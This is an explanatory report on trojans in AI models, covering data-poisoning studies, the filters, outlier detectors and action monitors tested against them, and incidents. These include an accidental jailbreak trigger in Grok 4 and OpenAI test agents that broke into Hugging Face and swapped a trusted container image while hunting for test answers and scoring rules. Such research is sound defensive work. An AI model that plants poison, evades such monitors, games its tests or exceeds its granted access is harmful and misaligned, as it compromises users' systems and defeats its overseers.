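Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a related problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He explained how to alter a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a form computers can run, so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. The altered compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both alterations to any new compiler that someone builds from that code with it.

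Thompson could then remove every trace from the source code, so someone who read it would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from that clean code wouldn't help either, because the rebuild would have to use the altered compiler.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which he called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should do the same job.
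2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the two files will be identical.

The second compiler only has to be free of the same trojan, which is a much easier condition to meet than being trustworthy in general.

AI developers face a version of Thompson's problem when they train new models on text that older models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass hidden behaviour to its successors through that text. In some experiments, models passed on traits through data that looked harmless, but only to models built on the same base. A developer could therefore block that route by generating the data with an unrelated model, much as Wheeler uses an unrelated compiler. Openly poisoned text could still affect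 a model built on any base.

Wheeler's final comparison doesn't carry over to training. Two honest teams that train the same model with different random seeds will end up with different weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. If they share the seed, the data and the code, the weights should nearly match, but then the second team is just repeating the first team's run. The comparison is more useful for steps that always give the same output, such as converting a model or compiling the software that trains it.

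Wheeler's test is also limited because a match shows only that a compiler corresponds to its source code, and malicious source code would pass. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data together with the training program. Unlike a compiler's source code, trillions of words of training data are too much for anyone to read.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have staff use each system to check the others' output. If a trojan altered one model's answer, another model might contradict it. This protects the user only to the extent that the models have different weaknesses. If two developers collected the same poisoned web pages for training, both their models could respond to the same trigger.

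### Vetting by country of origin

A buyer who can't check how a model was made can still consider who made it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China did this for a whole country in their joint report of 20 November on Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download, adapt and rename them.

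According to Bot Mutiny, the committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also recommend barring these models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository in the preceding year.

A ban is attractive as a defence against trojans because it doesn't depend on finding them. The committees write that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which fits the evidence on testing. A government may also have a motive to plant trojans and the power to make a developer cooperate.

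But the evidence that Chinese developers have planted trojans is weak. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to politically sensitive topics. That looks like a trigger and a payload, but it could also be a natural trojan, since training a model to avoid certain topics might have unintended effects on its other work. Whatever the cause, the finding is a good reason not to use those models for sensitive code.

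To reduce risk, many companies run Chinese models on their own servers or on rented ones in the United States, as Airbnb does. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But running a model on different servers doesn't remove a trojan, because the trojan is in the model's weights.

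Critics had objected to this approach before the report came out. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that governments should handle the risk from Chinese models as they would the risk from any model, with mandatory safety testing. Such testing would catch weak safeguards and other faults that show up in ordinary use, but a well-made trojan would pass it. A trojan in an American model could pass in the same way, so the weakness of testing doesn't by itself justify treating Chinese models differently. The case for treating them differently depends on how much more likely a Chinese developer is to plant a trojan, which nobody has measured.

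Other objections concern cost and enforcement. In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The source has an obvious interest, but switching models does cost something. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most almost immediately, but one might take up to six months. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could enforce a ban on open-weight models. A rule for federal contractors would be easier to enforce, but it would still depend on knowing which products contain which models.

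A model's national origin is also less clear than the recommendations suggest. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model, and the committees cite a news report that American firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese AI companies. A rule based on origin has to define which components count, and officials would need reliable bills of materials to apply it.

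American origin doesn't rule out a foreign trojan either. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the compromised company is American, and the attackers get in with stolen credentials and poisoned public code. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and employees a moderate risk. A ban on Chinese models wouldn't stop either group from targeting an American developer. An attacker who poisons public web pages doesn't need to break in, because developers in every country collect training data from the same web.

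## Vetting the training data

Most of a large language model's training data comes from web pages that strangers write and can change at any time, so a developer can't secure it the way she secures her servers. She can choose which pages to use, keep an exact copy of them, filter out suspicious text, and check how the finished model responds to what remains. A buyer usually can't do any of this because she doesn't have the data.

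### Choosing sources and fixing their contents

LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned pictures, provides the pictures' web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the dataset's makers collected the list. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this delay. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of doing this for 0.01% of the dataset, or 40,000 pictures, at about $60.

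Hashes can prevent this. If the makers publish a hash of every picture they collected, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. She will also lose harmless pictures that a website has resized or compressed. The makers could avoid that loss by distributing the pictures themselves, if they have the storage and the legal right.

Wikipedia has a related weakness. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but a dataset built from a copy of the site keeps any that were still there when somebody made the copy. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to Souly, Rando and colleagues in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. A developer can reduce this risk by using only text that has stayed on the page for some time.

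Like a signature, a hash doesn't show that the data was safe to begin with. But if someone later discovers a trojan's trigger, a developer with an exact copy of the data can find out which source the poison came from.

Using only trusted sources would be safer, but they don't supply enough text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 97% of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages of every kind.

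### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% of them would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

Researchers found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trojan in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. The trigger was a fixed string, which was meant to make the model output gibberish.

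The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p) for a text of T tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

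One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

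success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

According to the formula, if a dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their results about as well.

An attacker gains little from making a model produce gibberish, though. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether a trojan planted this early survives later training.

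### More harmful payloads

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the web text. The payload was a command that downloads and runs whatever program the attacker has put online, which would give the attacker control of the user's computer.

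With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model produced this command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary feature of file names on the target's computers, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. Both figures count a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which is a reasonable measure for an agent that encounters the trigger many times. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

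But 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues didn't test the more effective trigger with so few documents, so the number needed for a reliable trojan of this kind is unknown, though it is probably far more than 250. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and commercial models are much larger than any they tested.

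Fine-tuning studies also disagree about how much poisoned data is enough to plant a trojan. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data.

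| Study | Payload | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 | Never took hold |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | Attacker's command | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | Attacker's command | About 500,000 | Worked on 10.5% of prompts |
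| Hu and colleagues, common trigger | Attacker's command | About 500,000 | Worked on 92.7% of prompts |

These results suggest that diluting poisoned data with more clean data won't help much, and can even make the unwanted behaviour more common. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), that behaviour was answering in German. Training on poisoned examples alone produced it at most 4% of the time, even with 100,000 of them. In one run with 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones, the rate was 92%. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect again.

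### Reading a sample of the data

Suppose an auditor reads a random 1% of the documents in a dataset that contains 250 poisoned ones. Each poisoned document has a 99% chance of being left out of her sample, so the chance that she reads at least one is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If she reads 0.1%, the chance falls to about 22%.

The first figure, 1%, is still a lot of text. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents, and 1% of them is 2.6 million. At a minute each, one person would need more than 20 working years to read them.

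She also has to recognise the poison. If she notices only one in ten of the poisoned documents she reads, her chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%, the same as if she had read a tenth as much. Gibberish would stand out, but web pages contain plenty that nobody planted. The poison that Hu and colleagues used looked like ordinary technical writing.

An AI model can read the whole dataset instead of a sample, but it may still fail to recognize poisoned documents. False alarms matter much less here than when scanning models. If a filter wrongly removed 0.1% of a dataset of 260 million documents, the developer would lose 260,000 documents, too few to make much difference.

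A filter that misses some poisoned documents still raises the number an attacker has to plant. If it removes a share d of them, an attacker who needs 250 to survive has to plant 250/(1 − d), which is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Planting more documents also gives the developer more chances to notice a pattern. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because so little is enough, which is true if the attacker can add as much as she likes.

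### What ordinary filters remove

Developers already filter web text heavily to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated this on stored copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

- The page has a comment section (3.4%).
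- The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text (71.9%).
- The page then passes the filters for length, repetition, language and quality (5.5%).

The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try nearly 190,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automated posting. Most of these pages would have no comments, so an attacker who could avoid them would need far fewer attempts.

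The filters stop most planted comments, but only because they stop most pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The filters score a whole page at once, so a comment of about 40 words barely affects the score of a long article.

A developer could block this route by removing comments before training, but would lose a lot of natural conversation. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Planted advertisements posed no threat in their tests because Common Crawl stores pages before advertisements load.

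Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, including gibberish. About two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, because a good rewrite preserves what a text claims.

### Looking for outliers

A filter can also look for examples that differ from the rest, without knowing what the poison looks like. The simplest version compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transfer* on published poisoned data whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The word comparison caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. An AI model asked to look for suspicious themes also caught every poisoned example, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones.

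More elaborate methods convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One of them, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which these lists vary most and flags the examples furthest out along it. This works if the poison causes much of the variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance Δ from the rest along some direction, the poison adds about ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction.

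In a fine-tuning dataset that is 5% poisoned, this exceeds the ordinary variance once Δ is about 4.6 times the ordinary spread, which is plausible for a distinctive trigger. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, Δ would have to be about 1,000 times the ordinary spread. This kind of outlier detection is therefore better suited to small, curated datasets than to a web crawl.

### Poison that looks harmless line by line

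The filters described so far work only if a poisoned example contains something suspicious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from examples that contain nothing suspicious. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the same one.

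The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. According to Draganov and colleagues, it almost vanished when researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A likely explanation is that models with the same starting weights store traits in the same way, so a student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other habits. An attacker would therefore need the developer to train a model on text from a compromised version of that same model.

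The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open-weight models only when they trained an adapter of a suitable size. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. In one test, training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%. Without the system prompt used in training, the share was only 13%. That makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to spread a trait, but the system prompt also worked rather like a trigger. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models too. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not apply there.

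Draganov and colleagues got a similar effect between unrelated models. They told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that hinted at the preference. Student models from several companies, trained on the remaining answers, still picked it up. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, named Reagan in 78% of its answers to questions about its favourites.

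None of the four main filters that Draganov and colleagues measured flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter had a full description of the attack. After the AI filter with the most information about the attack had removed the examples it flagged, the student model still named Reagan 68% of the time. Having another model paraphrase every answer cut this to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal, but in this student model paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of their four subjects, while the rate rose for the fourth, the United Kingdom.

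They also tested spectral signatures and three related methods, and none of them removed the preference. This is a weak test of outlier detection, because in most of their experiments every example was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from.

The effectiveness of this poison also depends on its share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who posts on public websites could hardly supply 40% of a company's fine-tuning data, but a data vendor could, and so could a compromised model that the company uses to write training examples. Draganov and colleagues turned the preference into a trojan by poisoning half of a 50,000-example dataset, so that mentioning Reagan made the student more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. They haven't shown that more complicated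 or harmful behaviour can spread this way, and they didn't test whether human reviewers would notice the poison.

### Triggers that never appear in the data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (2025), found another way that harmless examples can create a trojan. They trained a model to behave like the Terminator of the later films, who protects people. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it took on the goals of that film's killer Terminator. The training data contained only good behaviour, and the trigger and the payload came from what the model had already learned about the films.

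Banerjee describes a related experiment with a model trained on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly malicious.

A filter that judges each example separately has no reason to remove any of these examples, but one that looks at the whole dataset may do better. When Draganov and colleagues gave an AI filter a full description of the attack, it removed all the Hitler examples and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the others. A real defender wouldn't have that description, but could ask a model what a group of examples has in common and whether that resembles a known person or character. Betley and colleagues' trojans also rely on associations the model already has, which probably limits the attacker's choice of trigger and payload.

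### Poisoned records of agents at work

Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the recordings that two kinds of AI agent learn from, one that browses the web and one that handles customer service for an online shop. The poisoning was meant to make the agents send the user's private information to the attacker.

Directly poisoning 2% of the recordings was enough to make the trained agent leak information more than 80% of the time. The researchers also hid instructions in the websites and tools that the recorded agent used, so that it produced the malicious examples itself. This poisoned 2.3% of the web recordings, which led to leaks in 92% of tests, and 5% of the customer-service recordings, which led to leaks in 100% of tests.

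They then tried several defences. Two were commercial-style safety filters that screened the recordings before training. The others monitored trojaned agents in use, and in those tests the customer-service agent handled airline tasks instead of shop tasks.

| Defence | Web: malicious cases caught | Web: clean cases flagged | Customer service: malicious cases caught | Customer service: clean cases flagged |
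|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Firewall, screening recordings | 7.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Granite Guardian, screening recordings | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, judging actions | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini, judging actions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5, judging actions | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |
| Watch the Weights, monitoring the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The safety filters did no better than flagging recordings at random. They check for problems such as harmful requests and attempts to break a model's rules. Here, each malicious step was an ordinary-looking call to an outside service, wrong only because the user's task didn't require it. Watch the Weights flagged almost everything because the researchers had set it up using examples from a different kind of task.

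The GPT-5 results are more encouraging than they first look, since GPT-5 mini made no mistakes on the web tasks. The researchers used these models only to judge actions, not to screen the recordings. A judge that saw the user's goal and the whole recording might do much better, and Boisvert and colleagues recommend developing one. In the web tests, the trigger was text that human visitors couldn't see, so a developer could also compare what the agent read with what the page displayed.

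Boisvert and colleagues stress that the poisoned agents did better at their tasks than the original models, which could make the poisoned data look valuable. Agents trained on clean recordings also did better than the original models. The larger customer-service agent completed 42% of tasks after clean training and 35% after training with 5% poison. A developer with only the poisoned data could not make that comparison.

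### Running the data through the finished model

Filters have to detect poisoned data before it has affected a model. Banerjee suggests running the stored training data through the finished model, which avoids this problem and could catch poison that looks innocent to a reader, as long as the documents contain the trigger.

Running a model on all the training data takes a lot of computation, but not a prohibitive amount. A common rule of thumb puts it at about a third of the computation needed to train on the same text. Recognising misbehaviour is harder. If half of 250 poisoned documents set off the trojan, there would be 125 incidents among 260 million documents. Gibberish would be easy to pick out, but insecure code would be much harder because clean models also write some. Banerjee thinks a developer could focus on the few kinds of behaviour that would be truly dangerous.

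Betley and colleagues' Terminator model would pass this test because the year 1984 never appears in its training data. Hu and colleagues also cite research in which the trigger of a more conventional trojan was missing from the data. Kaneko proved that a defender can learn any trigger rule planted through labels, but this doesn't help at this stage because the defender has no labelled triggers to learn from.

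### What later training removes

Poisoned web text enters at the start of training, and developers then fine-tune the model on data that comes mostly from private sources. An outsider who plants the poison can't control which of its effects survive fine-tuning.

Several experiments found that later training removes much of the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, this raised the share of answers favouring the chosen company by 19 percentage points, but the increase fell to under 3 points after clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that switched from English to German when they saw a trigger. After 100 or more examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo. After similar training, it almost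 never worked in a smaller open model.

Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their largest model, the file-name trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. Boisvert and colleagues' trojans also kept working more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

The difference may come from what the clean data covered. Graf and colleagues' bias had no trigger, so it could show up in any conversation about the companies, and ordinary fine-tuning could correct it. Souly and colleagues' examples trained the model directly against answering in German. Hu and colleagues' clean data trained the agent to use a computer but did not train it to change its response to the trigger. If this is right, a developer can expect later training to remove general biases and trojans whose payload she has thought to train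 against, but not other trojans.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions as well as its data. Whatever the trigger, their trojaned agent has to run a command to do any harm, so a company can run agents on isolated machines or require a person to approve risky commands. These safeguards wouldn't stop a coding assistant that writes subtly insecure code, because the company wants it to write code.

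## Tampering found outside the laboratory

Reports of AI "backdoors" cover four kinds of event. Attackers put malicious code in a model's download. Models pick up trigger-like behaviour by accident. Researchers plant trojans to show what is possible. Finally, an attacker could plant a trojan in a model's learned behaviour and use it against real victims. Only the last is a real trojan attack, and counting the others would make such attacks look common.

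### Malicious code in downloads

Criminals already use model-sharing sites to spread ordinary malware. In May 2026, someone put up a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models and datasets, with a malicious script for loading the model. According to AI Shield Daily (2026), a security blog, researchers at HiddenLayer noticed that the instructions put odd emphasis on running this script instead of loading the model the usual way. The malicious code was in a readable script, so a careful user or a malware scanner could have found it.

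Add-ons for AI agents have the same problem on a larger scale. The security firm Koi.ai examined about 10,700 of them on one marketplace and found that 824, or nearly 8%, were malicious. FDD (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, presents this as evidence that adversaries can put backdoors in agents. In discussing triggers, it also mentions BRICKSTORM, a tool that Chinese state hackers used to get into business software. Neither of these cases, nor the Miasma worm, which stole credentials, involves behaviour that a model learned in training.

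### Triggers learned by accident

The best-known accident involves Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get around models' safety rules, on GitHub and the social network X. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on so many X posts with these jailbreaks that a prompt containing little more than Pliny's name removed the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this.

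Banerjee's account is secondhand and describes no controlled test. The model might instead have looked up the name online and followed the jailbreaks it found, in which case its weights would contain no trigger. Repeating the prompt with web access off would help show which happened. If Banerjee is right, one person's public posts created a working trigger in a commercial model, and neither xAI's data filters nor its later training prevented it.

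A case from October 2026 is harder to classify. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be vulnerable. As with the Chinese models that wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politics, this could be a planted trojan or a natural one, and only evidence about how Alibaba trained the model could show which.

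An effect of this size is also easy to miss. Suppose 20% of the programs that a model writes for other customers have a serious flaw. A 19% increase would raise this to about 24%. A tester would need about 1,850 programs for each type of customer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A single contractor would have no comparison group, and would probably conclude that the model just makes mistakes.

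### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers published several demonstrations in 2026 that came close to a real attack. In July, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a trojan in an open-weight model for less than $100, as the French technology site Developpez.com describes in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. The trojan could run an attacker's code on the user's computer or steal confidential data. It activated only under specific conditions, and the usual safeguards didn't catch it.

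The price is too low to deter attackers, but it covers only altering the model. An attacker would still have to get people to use the altered copy, for example by publishing it under a trusted name, and the demonstration doesn't show how often that would work.

Microsoft published two studies in the same week of November. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers could hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Either route can lead the agent to run the attacker's code, but they call for different checks. A company that trains an agent on someone else's dataset can at least search the data for suspicious examples. If it starts from a poisoned checkpoint, its own data may be clean, and searching that data would not reveal the attack.

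The other study, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes a technique called Lazarus that needs no training. By editing fewer than ten neurons, the researchers reported, they made a capable agent run an attacker's command when it sees a trigger. They also found that advanced AI agents could spot the abnormal weights. This agrees with the AI audits in *TrojanMaxxing*, though neither result covers an attacker who adapts to the audit.

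Microsoft said that it had not yet seen anyone use the Lazarus technique in the wild, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). Security news coverage of Lazarus, including *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), could give the impression that an attack had taken place. Microsoft's statement covers only Lazarus, not other ways of planting a trojan.

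### What a count of zero means

None of these cases is a confirmed attack in which someone planted a trojan in a model's learned behaviour and used it against a victim. Companies and governments may have investigated other cases without saying so.

The closest thing to a real attempt at poisoning is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects with little reliable coverage, which suggests that the chatbots found the sites by searching the web. Even if the articles had changed a model, they would have given it a general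 bias rather than a trojan, because the change would have had no trigger.

Trojan attacks may really be rare. An attacker who poisons public data can't be sure the poison will get through filters or survive later training, and may have to wait months for the next model. Stolen passwords and malicious add-ons work immediately. Most criminals have little reason to choose the slower method, though an intelligence service might have reason to.

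Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing or reporting them. A dormant trojan causes no incident. If a trojan inserts a security flaw, the flaw looks like an ordinary programming error, and a company that traces it to its AI model may choose not to disclose it. Banerjee makes this point about sabotage in general, where the public examples are mostly operations that someone exposed, such as Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

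A lack of public cases rules out little if real trojan attacks are unlikely to be exposed. Let s be the chance that an attack is discovered, correctly identified and made public. The chance that none of k attacks has become public is then (1 − s)^k. If s is 50%, five attacks would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so having no public cases would be good evidence that attacks are very rare. If s is 1%, there would be a 37% chance of no public case even after 100 attacks, and it would take about 300 attacks to bring that chance down to 5%. Nobody knows s, but the poor record of detectors against unfamiliar trojans suggests that it is low.

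Case reports can show that tampering is possible and how it happened, but measuring how often it happens requires a known total and a reliable way to check each item. Koi.ai had both, because its researchers could examine every add-on on the marketplace. An equivalent survey of models would need a detector with an extremely low false-alarm rate, and no published detector has one. Malicious code will make up most of any list of incidents, partly because it is more common and partly because it is much easier to find.

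### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents had no trojan, and nobody had told them to attack the site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored. Still, the break-in tested whether the site delivers the file the publisher uploaded, which every buyer of open-weight models depends on.

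The agents gained enough access to make this a serious question. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that those accounts could write to the site. On 13 July, they changed a private source repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. The proposal was closed, and the change did not reach any released software.

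Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, states that the company had verified that its software packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) were clean. For public models and datasets, the company made the weaker claim that it had "found no evidence of tampering". Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states more firmly that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

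Hugging Face based the timeline on the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls such statements "bounded findings", since a company can find no unauthorised release even though an intruder had the access to make one. METR's report doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because METR studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, and checking OpenAI's own account was outside its scope.

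There is therefore no public evidence that anyone altered a model on Hugging Face. But these agents were looking for test answers and scoring rules and had no reason to plant a trojan, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an attacker with the same access would do.

Agents in OpenAI's own systems tampered with an internal software distribution service, making it serve their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute. The image was a program, not a model, but a company that downloads models by name through a similar service could receive a swapped model in the same way. Checking the publisher's signature would catch such a swap.

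### What government tests could have found

While investigating the break-in, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model "vetted and ready" before an incident. The US government had just tested GLM-5.2, but not for trojans.

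*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, is dated 8 July, the day before the earliest action in Hugging Face's timeline. The Department of Commerce says CAISI's duties include assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. The assessment covers general abilities, hacking skills, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but lists no search for trojans.

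The hijacking test came closest to checking for a trojan. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether an agent would follow them. GLM-5.2 followed none of the publicly known attacks, but it did follow some that CAISI's software developed specifically for it. A test like this could reveal a trojan only if the trojan's trigger happened to resemble one of the attacks or was something as common as an email.

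The coding tests might have missed a trojan even if they had triggered it. In one, the model had to fix 489 real software problems, and CAISI recorded the share of relevant checks that the altered code passed. Code can pass these checks and still contain a security flaw, so a model that inserted one every time could still have scored well.

CAISI's other published evaluations of Chinese models have similar aims. NIST reported on the performance, cost and security of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and later evaluations measured DeepSeek V4's abilities and cost and Kimi K3's hacking skills. But one evaluation shows how a test can find behaviour that depends on a condition. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The testers found this because they thought to compare languages. Comparing customers by nationality,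 as in the Qwen3-Coder case, uses the same approach, which can't find a secret password that no tester would think of.

CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, so it could also have run a scanner such as Microsoft's or had an AI agent look for suspicious edits. Either might have caught a simple trojan, but a clean result would not have ruled out one built to evade such checks. The result would also have applied only to the file CAISI tested, a compressed version of the model.

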